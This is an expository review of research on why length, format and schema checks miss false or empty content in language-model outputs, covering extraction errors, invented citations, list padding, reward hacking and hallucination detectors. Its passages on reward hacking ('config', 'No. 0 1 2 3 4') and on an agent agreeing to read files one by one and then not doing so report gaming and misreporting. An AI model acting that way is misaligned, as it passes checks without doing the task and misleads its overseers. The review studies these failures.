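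Numeric range checks also miss wrong values that are physically plausible. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) reports that a model extracting layer widths from scientific text returned 0.38 and 1.3 instead of 3.8 and 13.0, probably because it confused nanometres with ångströms. The system compares each value with a permitted range and checks that related lists have equal lengths. The range check can reject 0.38 only if its minimum is higher.

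A stronger check requires each value to appear in the source. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) applies this check after a syntax check, then tests whether the amounts in different fields add up. For TechCorp, searching the article would catch the invented 2.7 but not 2.3, which the article gives as the analysts' forecast. Adding up the amounts on an invoice can catch one wrong price, but not two errors that cancel out.

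*ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from business documents, would catch the confusion between revenue and forecast. It compares each value with a reference answer and separately tests whether the system can show where on the page the value came from. A correct location earns no credit if the value is wrong. These checks need more than the output and the constraint: they also require a reference answer for every field and verified locations in the documents.

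### Wrong values in valid structures

Extraction tasks provide the clearest measurements, because researchers can score the structure and the values separately. On passages from Wikipedia, Singh and colleagues found that 99.97% of GPT-5.4's outputs matched the schema, but only 48.6% matched the reference answer in every field. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right. The strict scoring explains some of the mismatches, but others are clear errors. For example, one model returned "25 to 35" as the age range of a product's target market, when the transcript said 15 to 35.

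Singh and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the schema during generation makes the values more accurate, using 115 meeting transcripts that were much harder than the Wikipedia passages. An output that breaks the schema scores zero for its values, so a lower share of valid outputs lowers overall accuracy. Dividing accuracy by that share roughly removes this effect.

| Without → with enforcement | Outputs matching the schema | Correct values, all outputs | Correct values, valid outputs only |
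|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

In this test, enforcing the constraints changed the share of valid outputs by 6 to 10 points but the accuracy of those outputs by less than one point.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measures these errors with the *wrong-valid-schema rate*, the share of all outputs that match the schema but fail the task. Ray asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt simply asked for JSON, every entry matched the schema but 17 were wrong, a rate of 8.5%. Most errors were in the duration or the topic. In a separate run with an enforced schema, one request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes, which a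 calendar program would accept.

The rate also depends on the task. In *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on five business tasks through six software setups and flagged any valid output whose automatic task score was below 0.99.

| Task | Valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
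| Extracting fields from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
| Routing support requests | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

Shapiro and colleagues treat the flags as possible errors until people have reviewed them. The figure for summaries may be low partly because the scoring checks for expected facts and penalises forbidden terms, so it could miss a made-up claim that uses none of those terms.

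In *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* (Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o extracted 36 fields from each of ten Austrian medication leaflets, and software converted them into a standard format for health data. Human reviewers found no format errors, and every converted leaflet passed validation. But the precautions field was right for only two of the ten leaflets, drug interactions for three and side effects for four. Most of these errors were missing or wrongly grouped information rather than invented information, and a field counted as wrong if even one item was missing. Twenty of the 36 fields were right for all ten leaflets.

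Reference data can contain errors too. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model's values conflicted with the routine hospital data in 8.6% of test cases. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong, so a conflict does not always mean the model made the error.

A response can also fail a format check even though its content is correct. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, asked models for a verdict in JSON. Only 34% of MiniMax-M3's 872 responses parsed. A more flexible search found a verdict in all 872, and 70% of those verdicts were correct.

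### Summaries within the limit

Evidence on length is less direct, because studies seldom report how many of the summaries that stayed within the limit were unfaithful. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), models were asked to write summaries of at most 100 words, and the larger models mostly stayed close to the limit. A second model then scored each summary for consistency with its source. For the best model, Gemma 7B, 75% of summaries passed the threshold. The paper reports length and consistency separately, so we can't tell how many of the other 25% stayed within the limit.

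A length limit can make summaries look more faithful. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, found that simple structural constraints, such as length limits, reduced unfaithfulness by up to 30%. One possible reason is that a short summary makes fewer claims. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with m claims has at least one unsupported claim with probability

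1 − 0.99ᵐ

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 9.6% for ten claims and 4.9% for five. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found such an effect of length in answers based on retrieved documents. Concise answers scored higher for faithfulness than verbose ones, but verbose answers scored higher after adjustment for length.

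Readers can find unsupported claims that no length or format rule would detect. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, had a reviewer compare 96 summaries of clinical trials, generated by older OpenAI models, with the original abstracts. The prompt set a standard structure and listed the facts to report. About 15% of the summaries omitted the number of participants or got it wrong, and four included information that was not in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries, one gave the wrong number of participants and two described the comparison group incorrectly.

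### Instructions about process

Some instructions concern how the model works rather than what it writes. A user might tell an agent to read each of 50 files separately before reporting on them. The agent could instead process all the files with one command and produce an identical report. A program that checks only the report could not determine whether the agent followed the instruction.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, instructed six models to read files individually and logged every tool they used. With the default wording, the models followed the instruction in none of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions and then did not. If a report from such a session also states that the agent opened every file, that statement is false but would pass length, format and language checks.

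The result depends heavily on the setup. When the prompt explicitly prohibited reading files in batches, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time and GPT-4o never did. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to about 75%. A single researcher ran the study on older models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents ignore such instructions.

Shin also asked people to judge compliance from the text alone. By majority vote, nine raters recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. The result would be the same if the raters had assumed that models never comply, so it is weak evidence about whether they could tell the difference. Language models given the same texts averaged 40 to 53% accuracy, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. Scoring the tool logs was at least 95% accurate.

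Shin argues from information theory that nobody can reliably tell from a text how it was produced. That is true when different processes produce the same text, but they often produce different texts. For example, if a file contains an error that a careful reader would mention, a report that leaves it out suggests that the agent did not read the file properly. A checker could search the report for that error, but only if someone had planted it and told the checker what to look for.

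### A thousand summaries

Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries, of which 60 exceed the word limit, 90 contain an unsupported claim, and 10 do both. An accurate word counter would flag only 10 of the 90 summaries with an unsupported claim and miss the other 80.

| | Unsupported claim | No unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the limit (fail) | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Within the limit (pass) | 80 | 860 | 940 |
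| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 60 summaries but misses 80 of the 90 with unsupported claims. It flags the other 10 only because they are also too long. If the developer discards all 60, the share of summaries with an unsupported claim falls from 9.0% to 8.5%, but 50 of the discarded summaries had no fault except their length.

In this example, an unsupported claim is about twice as common among the summaries that fail (17%) as among those that pass (8.5%). A failed check is therefore a weak warning sign, but the checker would miss most of the errors unless the two problems overlapped far more. Even if all 60 overlong summaries contained an unsupported claim, 30 others would still pass. If the model learned to stay within every limit but became no more accurate, all 1,000 summaries would pass, including the 90 with unsupported claims.

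## Does pressure to satisfy constraints produce false or empty content?

Pressure to satisfy a constraint can make content worse, although the thousand-summary example assumed that word limits don't affect accuracy. If a model has no true answer that fits the constraint, it may write a false one that does. And if developers reward a model for passing checks, it may learn to pass them with nearly empty answers.

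### Real papers in the wrong journals

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, deliberately gave models a constraint that was hard to satisfy. The prompt asked for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on a topic in computer science, where many of the best-known papers appeared at conferences instead. Niimi used 25 topics, such as federated learning and diffusion models, and ran each on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, once with reasoning and once with reasoning off or at its minimum. The models had to answer from memory. Twenty students looked up all 1,000 records in Google Scholar, and Niimi checked their work.

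Niimi counted a real conference paper or preprint as a *violation*, a real paper with details changed to look like a journal article as a *distortion*, and a record with no matching paper as a *fabrication*. The remaining records are real journal articles, as the prompt asked, though some contain small errors.

| Share of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
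|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Real journal article | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(One of Niimi's tables gives 8.8% for fabrication by GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but the record counts give 20 of 250, or 8.0%.)

In one distortion, a model attributed Autoformer, a well-known forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference, to an IEEE journal and made up a matching issue number and page range. One fabrication was a review of "privacy-preserving knowledge distillation" in IEEE Access, which covers so many subjects that almost any title looks plausible there. Of the 57 fabrications with reasoning, 25 were surveys or reviews.

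The bottom row of the table suggests a milder reading than Niimi's conclusion that reasoning models replace honest violations with distortions that are hard to detect. Reasoning cut GPT-5.2's violations by 61.6 points and raised false records (distortions and fabrications together) by 8.8 points, so real journal articles accounted for most of the improvement. For Gemini, violations fell by 40 points and false records rose by 12, from 12.8% to 24.8%. The increase in fabrication alone was statistically significant only for Gemini.

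Niimi also scored each record from 0 (no such paper) to 2 (a real paper with accurate details), whether or not it was a journal article. Both models produced more distortions with reasoning, but GPT-5.2's average score still rose from 1.48 to 1.56, while Gemini's fell from 1.57 to 1.37.

A program could confirm that the output was valid JSON with ten records and no empty fields, but it can't tell from a record alone whether the paper appeared in a journal. A search of the journal field for words like "Proceedings" or "arXiv" would reject an accurate record of a conference paper and accept one altered to look like a journal article.

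The prompt also gave the models no good way to indicate that they could not name enough suitable articles. It required every field to be filled in and banned any explanation, so a model could express doubt only in the field for its confidence that the paper existed. Niimi recommends allowing "I don't know" or a fallback answer. Every version of the experiment included the journal requirement, so it measures how reasoning changes a model's response to a constraint, but not how much harm the constraint does.

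In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four older models answer 144 academic questions from memory, giving five references for each. They then repeated the questions with a limit on publication dates, typically a five-year period ending in 2025. A program searched two scholarly databases for each reference. With the date limit, the share it could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. At most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the permitted dates, so a date checker would have passed nearly all of them.

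Some unconfirmed references were real. The program put uncertain matches in a middle category. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated, four real and 15 still unclear. But the share that the program labelled as fabricated also rose, from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet, probably because models have memorized fewer recent papers. By contrast, when the prompt asked for a survey of the field with eight references, Claude Sonnet's confirmed share rose to 47.5%.

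### Required fields and minimum counts

A required format can also push a model to invent content. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and question fixed and changed only the answer's format. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the question was how people had reacted. In prose, GPT-5.5 described a reaction in only one of 40 trials. When a JSON schema required a sentiment, a list of themes and a typical reaction, the model made them up in all 40. When the schema also allowed "insufficient evidence", the model never made them up.

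Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time under the required schema. The schema explains little of this for most of them, because eight of the nine open-weight models also invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. Those nine models rarely used the "insufficient evidence" option. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented nothing under the required schema, because it replied in prose that it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. A format checker would fail all 40 of those replies, even though it would accept the reactions GPT-5.5 invented.

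The type of field also matters. In a second test, the input was a support ticket for an untranscribed phone call. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation, since it could write "no quote available" in a text field. Usman concludes that the riskiest fields have a fixed list of values and no value for missing evidence. The inputs were artificial, but when the ticket included a transcript, the four closed models Usman tested filled in every field correctly.

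Requiring a minimum number of items can lead models to list too many. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) had eight open-weight models extract items such as requests or medications from 558 real documents. They knew how many items each document contained, and focused on documents with fewer items than the schema's minimum of three or five. For these documents, 34.5% of the lists had too many entries when there was no minimum, compared with 55.4% when the schema showed a minimum but it wasn't enforced. The minimum had no such effect on documents that contained enough items.

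In one example, an email contained a single request, about how someone divided their working time, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a background sentence and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan". Every entry came from the email, so even a check that compared the list with the email would have passed it. Most of the padding in the study was real text of this kind, and about half of it passed such a check.

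Barali and Paudel found no complete fix:

- Telling the model that fewer items were acceptable removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more real items.
- Allowing "N/A" under an enforced minimum cut the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%.
- Sending the validation error back to the model and asking again made padding worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

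Software libraries often retry automatically after a validation error, so they may turn a correct list that is shorter than the required minimum into a padded one. Minimums of two or more entries are uncommon in real schemas, though. Barali and Paudel found them in only 0.3% of the schemas in JSONSchemaBench, while 7.7% required at least one entry. Even a minimum of one can't be met correctly when the document contains no relevant items.

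### Does asking for more words produce more errors?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on length in open-ended writing, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Software split each biography into single facts and compared them with Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

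These percentages understate the effect on a reader. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains nearly nine times as many unsupported facts as a 100-word one (5 × 9.5 / 5.5 ≈ 8.6).

The researchers tested three explanations for the decline:

- *Early errors cause later ones.* They changed the first sentence of each biography to make it false and had the model continue. Accuracy in the rest of the text barely changed (91.2%, against 90.8% with the original sentence).
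- *A long text is harder to continue accurately.* They had the model write a section on the person's early life before a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered accuracy in the second by only 0.24 points.
- *The model runs out of facts it knows well.* They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Splitting the text between two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

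The third explanation fits best. It also suggests that a minimum length is riskiest when the model knows little about the subject. But the study used only one model, from 2024, and asked for "around" a given number of words instead of setting a minimum. The software disagreed with human annotators on about 11% of facts, which is higher than the error rates it was measuring, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

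### Answers that pass but contain almost nothing

A model can also satisfy a constraint by leaving out the answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on IFBench, the benchmark of unfamiliar constraints. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated response quality from 1 to 10. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to receive lower quality ratings.

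This was not because those models were weaker in general. All the models tested both with and without constraints scored well on the requests alone. Adding the constraints lowered their quality scores, with the largest drops among the models that best satisfied the constraints. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an explanation that scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00.

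Some of the drop in quality may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best summary under that rule will be poor. They checked IFBench's prompts by hand to guard against outright conflicts, but a constraint can still limit how good an answer can be. The judges rated answers against the request alone, on criteria that included depth and creativity, so they would mark down an awkward answer even if it was the best one the constraint allowed.

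That does not excuse "No. 0 1 2 3 4", since a full explanation can easily contain five numbers. But the average drop in quality combines the effect of such evasions with the unavoidable effect of odd constraints, and Yoon and colleagues do not separate the two. They also report no human ratings of quality. Using judges from three companies reduces the influence of any one model's bias, but all three could share a bias toward longer, more conventional answers.

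### What checker rewards teach

Training on checker verdicts can make evasive answers more common. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. In all three cases, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. That training also covered other tasks, so the researchers ran their own experiments on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using only prompts with checkable constraints.

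Across five model configurations, training on the checkers' results raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 but cut average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. On prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. On prompts it passed both times, quality still fell by 1.26 points. For example, a user asked for an explanation of a Python function in which no word appeared more than five times. The original model passed with a good explanation, while the trained model passed by answering only "config".

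Minimum lengths produce a different kind of empty answer. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example from a model trained with rewards from a checker. The prompt asked for the most profitable price for flowers and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model filled its answer by repeating the highlighted keywords "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview", and never started the calculation.

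Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. These examples are mostly empty rather than false. There is less evidence that training on constraint checkers makes models state more falsehoods. The closest is *Dancing in Chains* (2024), which used general instructions as training data and no checker rewards. The researchers took a LLaMA-7B model already trained to work from source texts and trained it further to follow instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, while its faithfulness on tasks such as summarising fell from 0.82 to 0.55. Faithfulness fell for both short and long outputs, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. The model may have lost some of what it learned in the earlier training.

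*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes how rewards could encourage falsehoods. If an evaluator does not look up citations, an invented one seems to support an answer as well as a real one does, so training on that evaluator's preferences does not discourage the model from inventing them. The paper tests this hypothesis by comparing versions of the same models from different stages of training. The same reasoning applies to Niimi's journal articles if the reward depends only on what the record looks like.

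### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why checker rewards favour empty answers. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the answer. The probability of an answer, given both the request and the constraint, is

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

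log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the answer satisfies the constraint, which is what the checker tests. The second measures how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone. "No. 0 1 2 3 4" scores high on the first term and low on the second, because almost nobody would answer a request for an explanation that way. A reward based only on the checker leaves out the second term.

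When researchers added a bonus for likelihood, measured as the average log-probability per token, as a remedy, Qwen3-1.7B learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), instead rewards likelihood within a range:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without.
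2. The software calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. The answer written with the constraints sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the answer written without them sets the upper bound, ℓ₁.
3. During training, the software calculates the same quantity, ℓ, for each new answer, always using the original model.
4. It combines ℓ with the checker reward r, the share of constraints that the answer passes.

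| Likelihood of the answer | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | r | no bonus for an answer that may neglect the request |
| ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1, if r is above 0 | favours answers that suit the request |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 | discourages repetition |

Suppose, with invented figures, that ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.8 for a prompt with one constraint. A proper explanation that passes the check and has a likelihood of −1.1 earns 1.1. A one-word answer that passes at −5 earns 1, and a repetitive answer at −0.3 earns nothing. A proper explanation that fails the check also earns nothing, so the one-word answer still beats it. (If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, there is no bonus, and answers above ℓ₁ still earn nothing.)

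| Average of five configurations | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but improved constraint satisfaction only 43% as much as the checker reward alone. Quality on Qwen3-1.7B fell to 2.16 without the lower bound and to 3.51 without the upper bound. Some of the constraints were compatible with a proper reply. For example, one prompt asked for definitions of four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model trained on checker rewards listed only the four names, while the CALIF model defined each one, and both answers passed the check.

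The training results rely mainly on one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also preferred CALIF's answers to those of the model trained on checker rewards when it compared them directly. On three other benchmarks, which score answers against written criteria, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 measures, while models trained on the checker reward alone did so on 14, which suggests that the benefits extend beyond IFBench.

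CALIF does not test whether an answer is true. A fluent false statement can be a very likely output, particularly if the original model tended to make the same mistake. The method therefore protects much better against outputs like "config" than against a citation that puts a real paper in the wrong journal.

### Preference rewards and intent checks

Pyatkin and colleagues added a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people would like a response. An answer that passed at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 points otherwise. They measured general quality with AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of another model.

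| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and preference rewards | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference reward restored most of the lost quality, but the model kept less than half of its IFEval improvement and about a quarter of its IFBench improvement.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a similar bonus based on an LLM judge's score. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Tülu 3 8B scored 5.43 for quality and 26.89 for constraint satisfaction, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 with CALIF. The quality comparison is biased towards the judge-based bonus, because that judge used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation. CALIF's main advantage is that it needs no second model during training.

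Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its original behaviour by adding a KL penalty, which penalises changes in the model's token probabilities. With a strong enough penalty, Yoon and colleagues kept the quality of Qwen3-1.7B at its original level, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test called IntentCheck, in which an LLM judges whether an answer fulfils the purpose of the instruction. An answer earns a reward only if it passes both IntentCheck and all the constraint checks. If a model is asked for a blog title in double angle brackets and returns "<<title>>", the answer would satisfy a pattern checker but should fail IntentCheck.

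Guo and colleagues wrote prompts that invite reward hacking and used simple rules to detect it. The rules look for copied placeholders, dummy lists, repetition such as "p p p", and copied section markers. These tests were not used in the reward, so the model could not learn to avoid them. IntentCheck cut the share of prompts with detected reward hacking from 14.5% to 7.6%. When code alone determined the reward, the share peaked at 65.7% during training.

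IFEval scores did not reflect the shortcuts. A model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% but took shortcuts at a high rate, while the best model trained with IntentCheck, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 87.4%. The measured shortcut rates cover only the four kinds that the researchers anticipated. A one-word answer like "config" matches none of them, so the true rate of empty answers could be higher.

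## Which methods find the errors that constraint checkers miss?

To find an invented revenue figure, a program must compare it with something, such as the article, a reference work or the model's other answers. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify detection methods partly by the evidence they use. That evidence also determines which errors a method will miss.

### What each method compares

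An *entailment model* estimates whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, software gives the model the article first and the summary second. This works badly when the model gives a long summary a single score, because one wrong phrase is a small part of the whole. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, an entailment model called HHEM accepted most summaries when it scored each one as a whole, and found many more errors when it scored them in segments.

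*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a system that divides the text further, splitting the output into single claims and using a small entailment model to compare each one with pieces of the source of various sizes. The system flags the whole output if the model confidently finds that the source contradicts any claim. In the altered TechCorp summary, the claim that revenue was 2.7 billion would contradict the article's 2.1 billion. But if the article gave the wrong revenue, a summary that repeated it would pass.

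*Claim-by-claim fact checking* also splits the output, but looks up each claim in references such as Wikipedia or search results. Researchers used it to score the GPT-4o biographies described earlier. The method can't settle a claim that the references don't cover, and its score depends on how the software splits sentences. Suppose a summary says that TechCorp, a chip maker, earned $2.7 billion, and only one of those two details is correct. The summary scores 0% if the software treats the sentence as one claim, but 50% if it splits the sentence into two.

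*Sampling methods*, which need neither a source nor references, have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare the answers. Invented details often change between answers, while well-remembered facts usually stay the same. But a model may mistake the analysts' forecast of 2.3 billion for the revenue every time, and comparing its answers would then miss the error. Belikova and Rykov call consistency only an indirect proxy for factual support. Other methods estimate uncertainty from the model's token probabilities or internal activations, but they usually require an open model.

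A *trained detector* or an LLM judge reads the prompt, the output and any source text, and gives a verdict. It can look for almost any kind of error, including a contradiction between two sentences of the summary. When there is no source, it must rely on what it learned in training.

| Method | Compares the output with | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | the source text | errors copied from the source, omissions |
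| Claim-by-claim fact checking | reference works or search results | claims the references don't cover, omissions |
| Sampling | other answers by the model | mistakes the model makes every time |
| Trained detector or LLM judge | the prompt, any source, and what it learned in training | false facts it doesn't recognise |

The methods also produce different results for true additions, such as a correct founding year that the article doesn't mention. An entailment model should label the claim unsupported, while a fact checker should label it true, so the choice of method depends on whether the summary must be faithful to the article or only true.

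### A detector trained on inserted errors

Xu and colleagues trained models to classify errors into the 11 types described earlier, mark the wrong words and correct them. Most of their 90,172 training examples contain an error that GPT-4o inserted into a correct output. On their own test set, the largest detector, HAD-14B, was 89.1% accurate at deciding whether an output was hallucinated, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. Half of the test outputs contained an error, so guessing would score 50%.

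That comparison favours HAD-14B, because the errors in the test set came from the same process as its training data, although people checked and edited them. (The paper's results by error type imply a binary accuracy of about 86.6%, so they may come from a different run.)

HAD-14B did much worse on false statements about the world. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of errors found). The right-hand column gives the scores when the detector also received a passage retrieved from Wikipedia.

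| Error type | F1 | F1 with Wikipedia passage |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall error | 35.9 | 37.8 |
| Factual inference error | 26.9 | 52.2 |
| Fabricated entity | 81.5 | 98.0 |
| Fictional attribution | 70.5 | 87.9 |

HAD-14B correctly identified nine of 54 factual inference errors, such as events in the wrong causal order. It often labelled text with factual errors as free of hallucination, which Xu and colleagues attribute to a lack of background knowledge. Retrieval hardly helped with recall errors, perhaps because the search query included the false output and could return the wrong passage.

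The detector also did poorly on broken task requirements, the category that includes length and format. It correctly identified 45 of the 102 cases, for an F1 of 47.1. A word counter would do better on the length violations among them and would need almost no computation.

Results on other test sets depended heavily on where the errors came from. HAD-14B was 81.4% accurate on HaluEval's summaries, whose errors were deliberately generated with a language model. Its *balanced accuracy* was only 51.9% on FaithBench, which uses summaries by recent language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hallucinated outputs that a detector flags and the share of clean outputs that it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The best detector in the comparison, a version of HAD-14B trained to decide whether an output is hallucinated without naming the type of error, reached 57.7%.

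SelfCheckGPT, which compares an output with other sampled answers, scored 45.7% on Xu and colleagues' test set, worse than guessing, but the test was a poor fit for the method. The outputs came from existing datasets, some with errors inserted by GPT-4o, while the five comparison answers came from Qwen2.5-14B. Two models can write different stories or poems from the same prompt without either making a mistake.

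Detection is also difficult in languages other than English. In *HalluScoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations in answers to Arabic questions, the best systems rated a hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a correct one about 77% of the time (an AUROC of 0.77), both on new questions and on answers from new models.

### Decision models and a generative judge

Judging every output with a large model can be expensive. A *decision model* is cheaper because it picks one of several predefined verdicts and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on 9,852 items from six datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy for each of the five types of hallucination covered.

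| Hallucination type | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% (pplx) | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) | 82.1% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7% (pplx) | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% (pplx) | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1% (pplx) | 78.9% |

The whole test cost about $30.80 with gpt-6-sol and $0.21 with pplx, a model from Perplexity. The researchers asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, so it might do better if it wrote out its reasoning first.

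The two models had the same balanced accuracy on context inconsistency, where the output conflicts with its source or goes beyond it. However, gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% of hallucinated outputs but wrongly flagged 28.8% of clean ones, while pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%. A newspaper that wants to catch every false claim would prefer gpt-6-sol, while a service that automatically discards flagged outputs might prefer pplx.

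pplx mainly missed outputs with few errors. It caught 96% of those with three or more marked errors but only 57% of those with one, compared with 99% and 91% for gpt-6-sol. This matters for short summaries, where one wrong figure may be the only mistake. On responses written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, its balanced accuracy was 54%, close to guessing.

gpt-6-sol's stated confidence is a poor guide for filtering out its false alarms. Averaged over the five types, its confidence was at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors.

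### Should a model check countable constraints?

The largest gap between gpt-6-sol and the decision models was on instruction inconsistency. Even gpt-6-sol missed 14% of the responses that broke an instruction and wrongly flagged 28% of those that followed every one. One line of code can catch the error in one test item, where the user asks for an answer without whitespace and the response is an ordinary sentence with spaces.

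But gpt-6-sol's 78.9% covers more than counting words. The 2,294 English responses from *IF-RewardBench* also have constraints on style, content and situation, and a response counts as a violation if it breaks any of its constraints. Some counting and formatting constraints are also hard to check with code. For "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words", a program must first work out which parts of the response are titles. To check that every adjective expressing a feeling is in bold, it must recognise those adjectives.

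Judges in that benchmark were better at checking numerical and format constraints than constraints on style and situation. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had an F1 of 0.68 for detecting broken constraints of all kinds, compared with 0.74 for people. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt judges, but it can't show how much better code would be at checking a simple word limit.

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. In their system, NSVIF, a language model splits an instruction into constraints and decides which ones code can check. The model then writes a Python program to check each of those, and a question for an LLM judge to check each of the others. A logic solver combines the verdicts. They tested NSVIF with GPT-4.1 on 820 English writing samples, each with at least one constraint of either kind.

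| Method, all with GPT-4.1 | F1 |
|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole response | 69.1% |
| Separate constraints, all checked by the model | 84.0% |
| Separate constraints, code where possible | 94.8% |

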